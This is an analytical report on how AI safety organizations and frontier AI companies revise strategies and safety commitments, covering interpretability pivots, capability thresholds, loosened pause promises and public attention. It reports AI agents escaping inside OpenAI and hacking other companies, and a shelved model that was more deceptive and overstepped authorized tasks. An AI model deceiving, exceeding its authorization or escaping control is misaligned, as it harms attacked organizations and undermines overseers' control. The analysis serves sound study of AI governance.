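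Several features made the decision easier. The team had tested the method on a task where it could fail, against an alternative that was easy to run. They could publish the negative result informally instead of writing a paper. They also kept their jobs and their subject, and gave up only a method. Google DeepMind's later account describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific safety problems, with progress measured on practical test tasks. The team saw this as a natural use of its researchers' skills. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the change with an example from Anthropic, where directly adjusting a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. MIRI, by contrast, had no next task ready when it gave up its research in 2020.

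AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that a month after DeepMind's announcement, Amodei still called for more work on understanding models from the inside and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He was not necessarily being stubborn, because DeepMind's result concerned one method, sparse autoencoders, and one main task. A critic argued that the experiment tested whether detectors work better when they rely on a few concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general rather than sparse autoencoders.

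In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga thinks the field turned away from sparse autoencoders when DeepMind made its announcement. Another study had found that sparse autoencoders, combined with automatic descriptions of their patterns, seemed to work as well on untrained models as on trained ones, a bad sign for a tool meant to reveal what a model has learned. But agarriga blames the AI-written descriptions, which should improve. If agarriga is right, one team's sensible decision led other groups to abandon a method too early.

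### A plan that outlived its assumptions

Changing a whole field's strategy can be harder than changing one team's. *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong by someone who had helped propose AI companies' responsible scaling policies, reviewed a plan that many people in AI safety had followed since 2024. The plan was to buy time, mainly through voluntary commitments by AI companies, then get useful research from AI that was powerful but not too powerful, and use that research to solve the technical and political problems. The last step got the least effort, and many people hoped to "wing it".

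The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that companies might agree to pause under certain conditions. It also assumed that people would need AI's help to solve alignment in time, that fairly weak models could provide that help, and that people could describe the problems precisely enough for those models to work on them. People therefore joined Anthropic, built evaluations, developed ways to control current models, and explored interpretability methods that AI might later extend.

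By 2026 several parts of the plan had failed. Other companies' policies were mostly weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had loosened its own. AI had advanced too fast for a slow plan, the most ambitious technical research had not produced major results, and the US administration was openly hostile to "AI safety". *Have we already lost?* still answers no and gives several reasons for hope, including that practical alignment work had gone better than expected, that Anthropic had become more likely to lead, and that the public distrusts AI.

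This is an unusual case of inertia because the plan's supporters had carried it out energetically. As the essay describes it, the plan had no condition for dropping it. The RAND planners' method would have paired each assumption with a signpost. For example, if no second company had made a firm promise to pause by the end of 2025, the plan's supporters could have moved some evaluation staff to legislation. Instead, by the writer's estimate, Anthropic's share of the field's talent, weighted by skill, grew from the largest of any organization in 2024 to a clear majority in 2026. The essay points out that this concentration is what should happen if helping Anthropic win is the right plan, but is dangerous if the company is wrong about something important.

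Readers disputed how much of the field this describes. One called it the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and said that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had worked to keep other plans possible. Another thought the claim that the field depends on AI companies was false for governance, policy and public opinion but plausible for technical work. A third explained that it is plausible for technical work because many of the most worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, which puts outsiders without access to the best models at a disadvantage.

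### Ties to AI companies

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (19 November 2026), Connor Williams argues that effective altruism, which supplies much of AI safety's staff and money, has grown too close to the AI companies. Williams also thinks the movement is too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants people who put humanity first to take the lead.

In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a farewell post on the effective altruism movement's forum, the writer gave up on trying to influence people on the AI industry's "money and glory payroll". One reader replied that they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, partly because of the writer's earlier posts. The reader agreed that some effective altruists make the danger worse by working on AI development and should stop, but objected to blaming everyone.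 A reply also cited a survey in which only 5% of the forum's users wanted to accelerate AI.

The replies show that many members want AI to slow down, but not that the movement is free to act on that wish, because someone can favour a pause and still depend on an AI company for a salary, a grant or access to models. Chen's question about how much of the field's money comes from AI wealth would be a better test. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped pay for this autumn's campaigns for AI regulation, which is some evidence against Williams.

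Such ties are not sunk costs, because leaving means giving something up. Access to the best models is a good reason to stay if the research needs it. Shares that a researcher would forfeit by resigning are a loss to the researcher but not to the field's mission, so a group should not count them when it chooses a strategy. They will still influence the people deciding, so board members should declare them before voting.

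### Changing too far

Abandoning good work too early is as much a mistake as continuing bad work. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. According to the essay, many prominent people and organizations act as if only making AGI go well matters. It warns against letting this shift go too far, with large organizations and political alliances replacing the ideas that led people to AI safety.

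A group that switches completely also makes it harder to go back. In the trainers' table of payoffs, a group doing quick work should return to teaching when the probability of short timelines falls below 0.455, if returning lowers its payoff by 1. If the group had disbanded its course, its teachers would have left and the university would have found another partner. If returning then lowered its payoff by 3, the probability would have to fall below 0.273. The milestone followed by two contrary signs would leave the trainers at 0.4, as before, which is low enough for a group with a surviving course to return to teaching, but a group without one would need a third contrary sign.

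If the value of each kind of work grows in proportion to the staff, moving all ten at 0.727 is worth 4.45 on average, and moving five while keeping five on the course is worth 3.95. The trainers would give up about 0.5 to keep the fallback, which is a small loss if they think they may need it.

### Remedies with some evidence

Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross advised organizations to let someone else decide whether to continue a project, since only the people who started it would feel the need to defend it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this advice in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (1989) on 123 employees of an engineering firm, all with managerial experience. Each imagined that the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget trying to win a customer who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop, or risk the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting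 everything back. Stopping meant losing $60,000, and continuing meant losing $80,000 on average.

| | Praised for the earlier decision | Criticized for it |
|---|---|---|
| The participant had approved the spending | 21 of 31 continued | 9 of 29 continued |
| A predecessor had approved it | 11 of 28 continued | 15 of 30 continued |

Changing who decided made little difference overall. Half of those responsible for the first decision continued, compared with 45% of those who were not. Praise had a much larger effect on people who were responsible, 68% of whom continued after hearing that their judgment had been good. Dunegan and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep the original manager and describe poor results bluntly. But they changed the wording of the options along with the praise, so the experiment can't show which change had the effect. The trainers could still ask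 a board member who didn't found the programme to decide whether the trigger has been met, since this takes little effort.

Preset limits have better support. Experiments by Chip Heath and others found that people who set a budget for a project become less willing to continue once they have used it up. But they sometimes stop a project that is still worth finishing, because a spending limit, unlike the trainers' formula, ignores how close the work is to completion. DeepMind's team used a better kind of limit, because their test measured whether the method was useful and not how much it had cost. A training programme could similarly decide in advance to stop recruiting if fewer than half of a cohort find research work within six months.

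Telling people what else they could do with the money also helps. In experiments, people told about alternatives have been less likely to persist with a failing project. At each quarterly review, the trainers' director could compare the likely results of training another cohort with those of a year's policy work by the same five people.

Outside review looks promising but has less evidence behind it. Kadous and Sedor (2004) found that external consultants could be an effective check on escalation of commitment. Safety groups have difficulty finding reviewers who know the subject and have no stake in the answer, especially if most of the field's best technical people work at one company. The trainers have an easier task, because a former legislative aide and the head of an unrelated course could together judge most of their plan.

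## Whether written commitments hold when the trigger fires

The trainers' board can adopt a sensible rule and find an honest outside reviewer, but still refuse to move five people on the day METR publishes the figure that triggers it. Safety groups have almost no record of keeping or breaking such rules. AI companies have been writing capability triggers since 2023, and they have far more money at stake when one is met.

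### Thresholds with consequences

In a frontier safety framework, a company lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards it must have ready before it releases a model with one of them, or in some cases before it trains anything stronger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR compared twelve published frameworks in 2025, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

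Like Karnofsky, Painter (2025) reports in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that these commitments lead companies to start hiring for security and safety before any threshold is crossed. Painter runs METR's policy team, which helped to invent these frameworks, and so has an interest in their success.

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting important software vulnerabilities. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and released it on 23 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls its safeguards the company's strongest so far.

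OpenAI kept applying the label as the ability spread to cheaper models. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave a model in the faster Instant line a High rating for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, covers three models and treats even the cheapest as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, but none as High in AI self-improvement. The threshold therefore had consequences, but following it doesn't seem to have been hard for OpenAI in any of these releases. Outsiders can't tell how many of the safeguards OpenAI would have added without the threshold.

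Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, was so good at finding vulnerabilities that Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, although no threshold required this restriction. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided. Anterola and colleagues point out that the revision that month dropped the category. Under OpenAI's definition, Mythos Preview would probably have counted as High.

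Both companies imposed restrictions in response to similar abilities, Anthropic by judgment and the other by rule. This is a point in favour of discretion. But outsiders would have had no promise to hold Anthropic to if it had chosen not to impose restrictions, and a company under more pressure might have made that choice.

### A threshold that was hard to read

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example of a trigger that people could dispute for a long time. It is met if models become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met by a dramatic acceleration, which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have expected, and at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. For the acceleration to count, it must be plausible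 that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling.

The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' output. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models improve ninefold. At twice that rate, one year brings two normal years of progress, which is an 81-fold (9²) improvement.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR reviewed the report in May and concluded that it did not adequately support this rating. It criticized the staff survey and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before AI could fully automate it. METR would probably have rejected the rating on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of later evidence from its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and because there was no public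 sign that the model had automated a whole field.

On 8 July, Anthropic revised the threshold so that it would not be met if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if AI made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate, and that the threshold should identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI doubled it back to normal, the threshold would not be met, even though AI would be contributing as much as in the case the threshold describes.

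*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's tests were of little help by August because its models had reached the top of the best task-based ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its August report than in the public one that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. The private version's central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

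| Date in 2026 | Statement about the threshold |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic tells the public that AI has not yet doubled its pace |
| First week of November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic does not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met it, but is uncertain |
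| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The November finding comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). As before, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but disagreed with the step in Anthropic's reasoning just before that conclusion. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review, thought its findings on the pace of research showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

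Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements in the table can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The two statements are still confusing for anyone waiting for a trigger. If METR is right about July, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise the crossing, slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double.

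Crossing the threshold also did not require Anthropic to stop. It must get an outside review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions. It also plans ambitious security research and complete, searchable records of its internal AI development. It has promised to delay development only under certain conditions concerning its rivals.

### Promises that companies loosened

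Before 2026, both companies' frameworks already allowed for changes in response to rivals. Anthropic's October 2024 version said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

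METR's original proposal for these policies already included an escape clause for a company that thought the danger was intolerable and that stopping would make it worse. The company could continue, but it would have to notify the authorities, call for state intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real. In early 2025 Painter still wanted companies to work out what such a clause would require of them.

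Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its new policy dropped the general requirement to pause training. The original policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

In explaining the change, Anthropic said it had hoped the policy would lead its staff to treat safeguards as conditions for launching a model and other companies to adopt similar rules. It had also hoped to use each threshold to persuade companies and governments that a risk had arrived, and to have governments' help by the time the safeguards became too much for one company.

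In Anthropic's view, the first two hopes largely came true. It built better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The other two did not. Its tests could not establish whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold, and more powerful models were available before slower laboratory studies were complete. Governments had acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. One company might also be unable to build the safeguards for later levels by itself. A RAND report had found that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

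Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards in a way that made them easy to comply with, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated the steps it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it recommended to the whole industry, and did so before its models reached the higher levels.

Anthropic also argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

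Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on this argument. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have an equally capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with equally capable models are safe, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. In the most likely case, a close race in which some rivals are careless, it has promised no delay, though it says it would strongly consider one. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

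The argument about competition is serious, but almost any company could use it to justify continuing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and complains that it changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

The policy's changelog gives this complaint some support. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because staff had been rushing tests instead of improving them. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive online as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, having decided that the threshold it had chosen did not call for them. In May 2025, the month it first switched on those safeguards, it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It said the main danger was many people getting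 round a model's restrictions rather than a few employees stealing the model.

Other changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026 the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request an outside review, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose that it has made redactions. Each of the loosening changes has a plausible reason, but a board that wants an easier rule can nearly always find one, so outsiders learn little from it.

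Some promises fail even though the company hasn't revised them. In August Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before it noticed. But it has met at least one goal that it never called binding. It planned to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good as all the participants in its public bounty programme at finding ways round its chemical and biological filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026. The goal was not trivial, since Anthropic had only moderate confidence of succeeding, but meeting it did not require holding back a product.

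### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI did hold back a product in autumn 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Reuters, 28 September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. In November OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

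This delay is the best evidence in the record that a company will give up a release for safety. It is weaker evidence that companies will act on capability triggers, because a dangerous ability didn't cause the delay. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that the delay was short. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would withhold a well-behaved and very profitable model for a year because the model was too capable.

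### Why promises come apart

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* why even a sensible and honest planner may fail to carry out the best plan. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain and the government spends nothing on dams. If people believed that the government would never protect the plain, they wouldn't build there. But they know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the government's best choice, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, but the result is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

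A company's promise to pause has the same structure. Making the promise brings benefits at once, in trust, in recruits and perhaps in lighter regulation. Keeping it brings the costs later, when the model exists. If C is what the company loses by holding the model back and K is what it loses by breaking its word, it will keep the promise only when

K > C.

Models become more valuable as they improve, and a pause becomes more expensive when rivals are close, so C grows. K grows only if someone raises it. A promise to pause could have been sincere in 2023, when AI models were mostly chatbots, and still offer little assurance by 2026.

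Laws are the obvious way to raise K. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the risk of losing control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. For now, holding back is mostly voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can see what an organization does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost calls voluntary company commitments the weakest design of the six arrangements studied. METR's reviews partly meet the first two conditions, though Anthropic could redact what METR published, but they don't meet the third because METR can't impose consequences.

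Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that new economic rules take effect only two years after Congress passed them. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Two years would be far too long in AI, but the trainers' three-month wait before a higher trigger takes effect applies the same idea with a more suitable delay.

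A rule has a cost too, because the board must sometimes follow it when it has good reason not to. The trainers can work out when this cost is worth paying. If the 80-hour milestone appears, the probability of short timelines is 0.727, a correct switch gains 4 and a false alarm loses 7. Suppose the board keeps the right to refuse. Let s be the share of false alarms that it would recognise and r the share of true alarms that it would wrongly dismiss. The right to refuse is worth having only if

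0.273 × 7 × s > 0.727 × 4 × r,

which means that s must be at least about one and a half times r. A board that could spot half of all false alarms should keep the right if it would dismiss fewer than a third of the true ones. A board of founders who love the course, looking at a half-taught cohort, might well dismiss more than that.

### If-then plans in individuals

Psychologists have tested if-then plans, which they call implementation intentions, for decades. Instead of resolving to exercise more, someone decides that if it is Tuesday and work has finished, they will go straight to the gym. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, meaning the average person with such a plan does better than about 74% of people who have only the goal. *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran,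 Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) covered 642 tests. Average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome, and plans worked better for people who strongly wanted the goal and had rehearsed the plan.

Effects can be smaller outside the laboratory. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) found that 33.1% of employees who got an ordinary reminder about their company's free flu vaccinations were vaccinated. A reminder that prompted people to write down a date and time raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points, but prompting for the date alone made no significant difference. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, found that planning had no measurable effect on how often people went to the gym.

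These plans mainly help people who want to act but forget, hesitate or get distracted. A company that expects to lose billions by pausing has a different problem, so the psychology has little bearing on frontier safety frameworks. It is more relevant to the trainers, who agree in December that they should move and might put it off in May.

An experiment by Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) is more relevant still because it tested groups deciding whether to keep funding a failing project. Groups that only set a goal of deciding well kept investing after bad news. Groups that also made an if-then plan to view the project as neutral observers, not responsible for the earlier decisions, cut their investment. The trainers could write that instruction into the agenda for the meeting held after the trigger fires. This takes little effort, though one laboratory result is little reason to expect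 much from it.

### Aid released by a flood forecast

Humanitarian agencies have tried commitments much closer to an organization's trigger. Flood aid usually arrives after the flood, because officials wait for proof of damage and then have to find the money. For floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, the United Nations emergency fund and its partner agencies agreed in advance which forecast would release money, how much it would release, and how the agencies would deliver the aid.

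In early July 2020, a forecast made about ten days ahead prompted the agencies to prepare. A week later, a shorter-range forecast triggered the release of the cash, and the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka (about $53) by mobile phone to more than 23,000 households.

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, compared these households with similar ones that had received nothing. Those with the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on bad terms. The cash was not assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of household that received it. The study also measures the value of early cash, not of having a rule. But it shows that several large organizations can act on a forecast within days,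 before the harm occurs, which the AI companies have found very hard to do.

The arrangement had several advantages over a company's framework. River forecasters had no stake in whether the money was paid out. The fund had already set the money aside, so nobody had to give anything up on the day. A false alarm would have done little harm, since $53 is useful to a poor family even if the river doesn't flood. In the terms used above, C was close to zero, and a very small K was enough.

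### What a safety group can learn from this

The trainers are more like the flood agencies than like Anthropic, because outsiders measure their trigger and they have no competitor to fall behind. The trainers' plan has no equivalent of the clauses about competitors, which did the most to weaken the companies' promises. The companies' retreat is therefore poor evidence that the trainers would retreat too.

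The cases where companies kept their commitments are not good evidence that the trainers would keep theirs, either. Companies mostly kept to thresholds that called for safeguards they could afford and had time to prepare. When they had originally promised to stop, they rewrote the promise before they had to decide whether to keep it. So the record shows that people keep easy written promises and tend to reconsider painful ones early, but not whether they keep a painful one when the trigger fires. For a small programme, a promise to end the course for good would be painful to keep, while a promise to move half the staff for a year would be fairly easy.

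The companies' other difficulties had little to do with money and could happen to ten careful people under no commercial pressure. Anthropic had no threshold for the ability that mattered most in April 2026, could not tell for months whether it had crossed another threshold, and failed to notice a lapse in its own safeguards.

The trainers also have a weakness that the companies lack, because their K is nearly zero. A funder could get them to move on time by promising a fairly small grant. Suppose the trainers overrate their teaching by half. After the milestone appears, they will value another year of teaching at 5.2 and the move at 4.5, so they will stay. A grant that they value at 0.75, payable only if they move within the thirty days, would change their decision. That is about a sixth of what they expect the move to be worth.

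One drawback of the grant is that it also pays them to move when they have correctly identified a false alarm. The funder could let the outside board members waive the condition if they publish their reasons.

The lapse in Anthropic's filters suggests the simpler precaution of having someone check METR's latest time-horizon figure every month and report it to the others, even when nothing has happened. At the current pace, trainers who overlooked the figure for eleven months would miss an eightfold increase.

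## Whether public attention or capability evidence moves groups

A number published by METR triggers the trainers' rule, so their plans depend on what AI can do. Groups that changed course without a rule also responded to public attention. MIRI moved to policy in 2023 partly because GPT-4 had impressed its staff and partly because the public and officials had begun to take the danger seriously.

Both are good reasons. In the trainers' payoffs, quick work is worth 6 if timelines are short and 4 if they are long, which assumes that legislators stay as willing to listen as they are now. Suppose a change in public attention multiplies both figures by k. If moving still costs 1, the trainers should switch when

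k(4 + 2p) − 1 > 10 − 9p,

which means p above (11 − 4k) / (9 + 2k). At the present level of attention k is 1 and the switching point is 0.636, as before. If attention makes briefings half as valuable again, the switching point falls to 0.417, and trainers who put the probability of short timelines at 0.4 are nearly ready to move without having learned anything new about AI. If attention drops and briefings lose a fifth of their value, it rises to 0.736. The 80-hour milestone would then no longer justify the move, because it raises the probability only to 0.727.

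### Policy windows and focusing events

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy to find out why governments act on a problem at one time and ignore it at another. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he argued that change usually comes when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political mood favours action. He called this a policy window. The proposals have often existed for years, while their supporters wait for a problem to attach them to. A window closes when the news moves on, when a sympathetic official leaves, when nobody has a proposal ready, or when people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have dealt with the problem.

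Elections and budgets open some policy windows on known dates. Disasters open others, which Thomas Birkland calls focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997). These are sudden, rare events that cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. Birkland found that the response depends on whether an organised group is ready to press for change. Earthquake scientists and engineers had long been organised, and after each earthquake they pressed Congress for measures to limit the damage from the next. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress talked mainly about relief.

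Public demand for action after a disaster can fade within a year. Gallup found that 58% of Americans wanted stricter gun laws in December 2012, days after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. A bill to extend background checks failed in the Senate the following April, and by autumn support for stricter laws had fallen to 49%.

### ChatGPT and the idea of a global pause

A few recent AI events brought much more public attention than capability evidence, or the reverse, which makes it easier to tell their effects on groups apart.

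| Event | New evidence about AI | Public attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | A large jump in ability | Little outside the field |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | A small improvement on models that OpenAI already sold to developers | An estimated 100 million users in about two months |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Agents attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack | Grew as details came out in August and September |
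| Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Mostly the opinions of insiders | A surge |
| METR's report on Anthropic, November 2026 | An outside estimate of how much faster the company was moving | National news coverage |

ChatGPT changed public opinion within a year. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 US adults and found that 38% were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same share as in 2021. When it surveyed 11,201 adults the following summer, 52% were more concerned than excited.

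In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), who helped write *AI 2027*, describes how public attention changed AI safety strategy. He sorts plans into two kinds. One aims for a global pause on AI development, preferably for decades. The other prepares for a race that nobody manages to stop, in which any companies that take the danger seriously would agree to halt together for as long as their lead over the others lasts, and spend that time on safety research with the most advanced AI they have. Until about 2023, people in the field mostly thought a pause had little chance and prepared for the race. After ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, they thought a pause was more likely than before and put more effort into getting one. They did not need to change their timelines to reach this conclusion.

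This is one participant's recollection, and the ChatGPT case does not cleanly separate the effect of public attention from that of capability evidence. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, less than four months after ChatGPT. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a six-month pause.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei saw the same public reaction but drew the opposite conclusion about a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models of that year couldn't act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The value of working for a pause can be treated as the chance of getting one multiplied by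 what people could do with the extra time. Alexander's account is about public attention, which raises the chance of a pause, while Amodei's objection is about capability, which raises how much researchers could learn during one.

Alexander now thinks "the pendulum has swung too far." He says newcomers don't know that anyone planned for a race. He also objects to people who want careful companies to stop alone and their employees to resign, with no plan for what happens if other companies continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that the world should seek a pause and prepare for a race, but not that every group must do both. He expects that reasonable calls to stop would help even in a race, and he denies that the field has settled on such calls. If Alexander is right, a change in the public mood led part of the field to abandon a fallback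 that it may still need.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in fits Birkland's definition badly because OpenAI knew about it before anyone else did. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and hacked other companies in July. They write that OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July and that outsiders learned how serious the break-in had been only in August. Public attention therefore peaked about four months after the problem began.

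The break-in drew attention, but it also showed how models behave when they have the chance, which no benchmark had shown. A group that changed its plans in August may therefore have been responding to evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares had no need to change their plans, since they had wanted a worldwide halt for years.

### September 2026

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). In the *TIME* article *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety.

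Amodei published his essay on the weekend of 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not cite Coxon's resignation, though a chief executive would probably not want to credit an employee who had just quit in protest.

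Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He was asking companies to take enough time to make their models safe, not to stop training them.

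Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him within days. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests other reasons the companies might welcome a slowdown. It could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, make it harder for smaller and Chinese rivals to catch up, and excuse a plateau in performance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. METR's November report weakens the idea of a plateau, because Anthropic's models had been improving faster, but it doesn't answer Karpf's question.

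President Trump had rejected a slowdown by 15 September because he feared losing ground to China. His administration then attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). On 29 September Trump nevertheless hosted AI companies at the White House and published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

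Advocates also acted. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI, on 13 October. Campaigns usually take more than a month to organise, so the founders may well have started before the surge.

Polls from these weeks found broad worry:

- In September CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
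- On 30 September Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies.
- A September survey of US adults by AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report.

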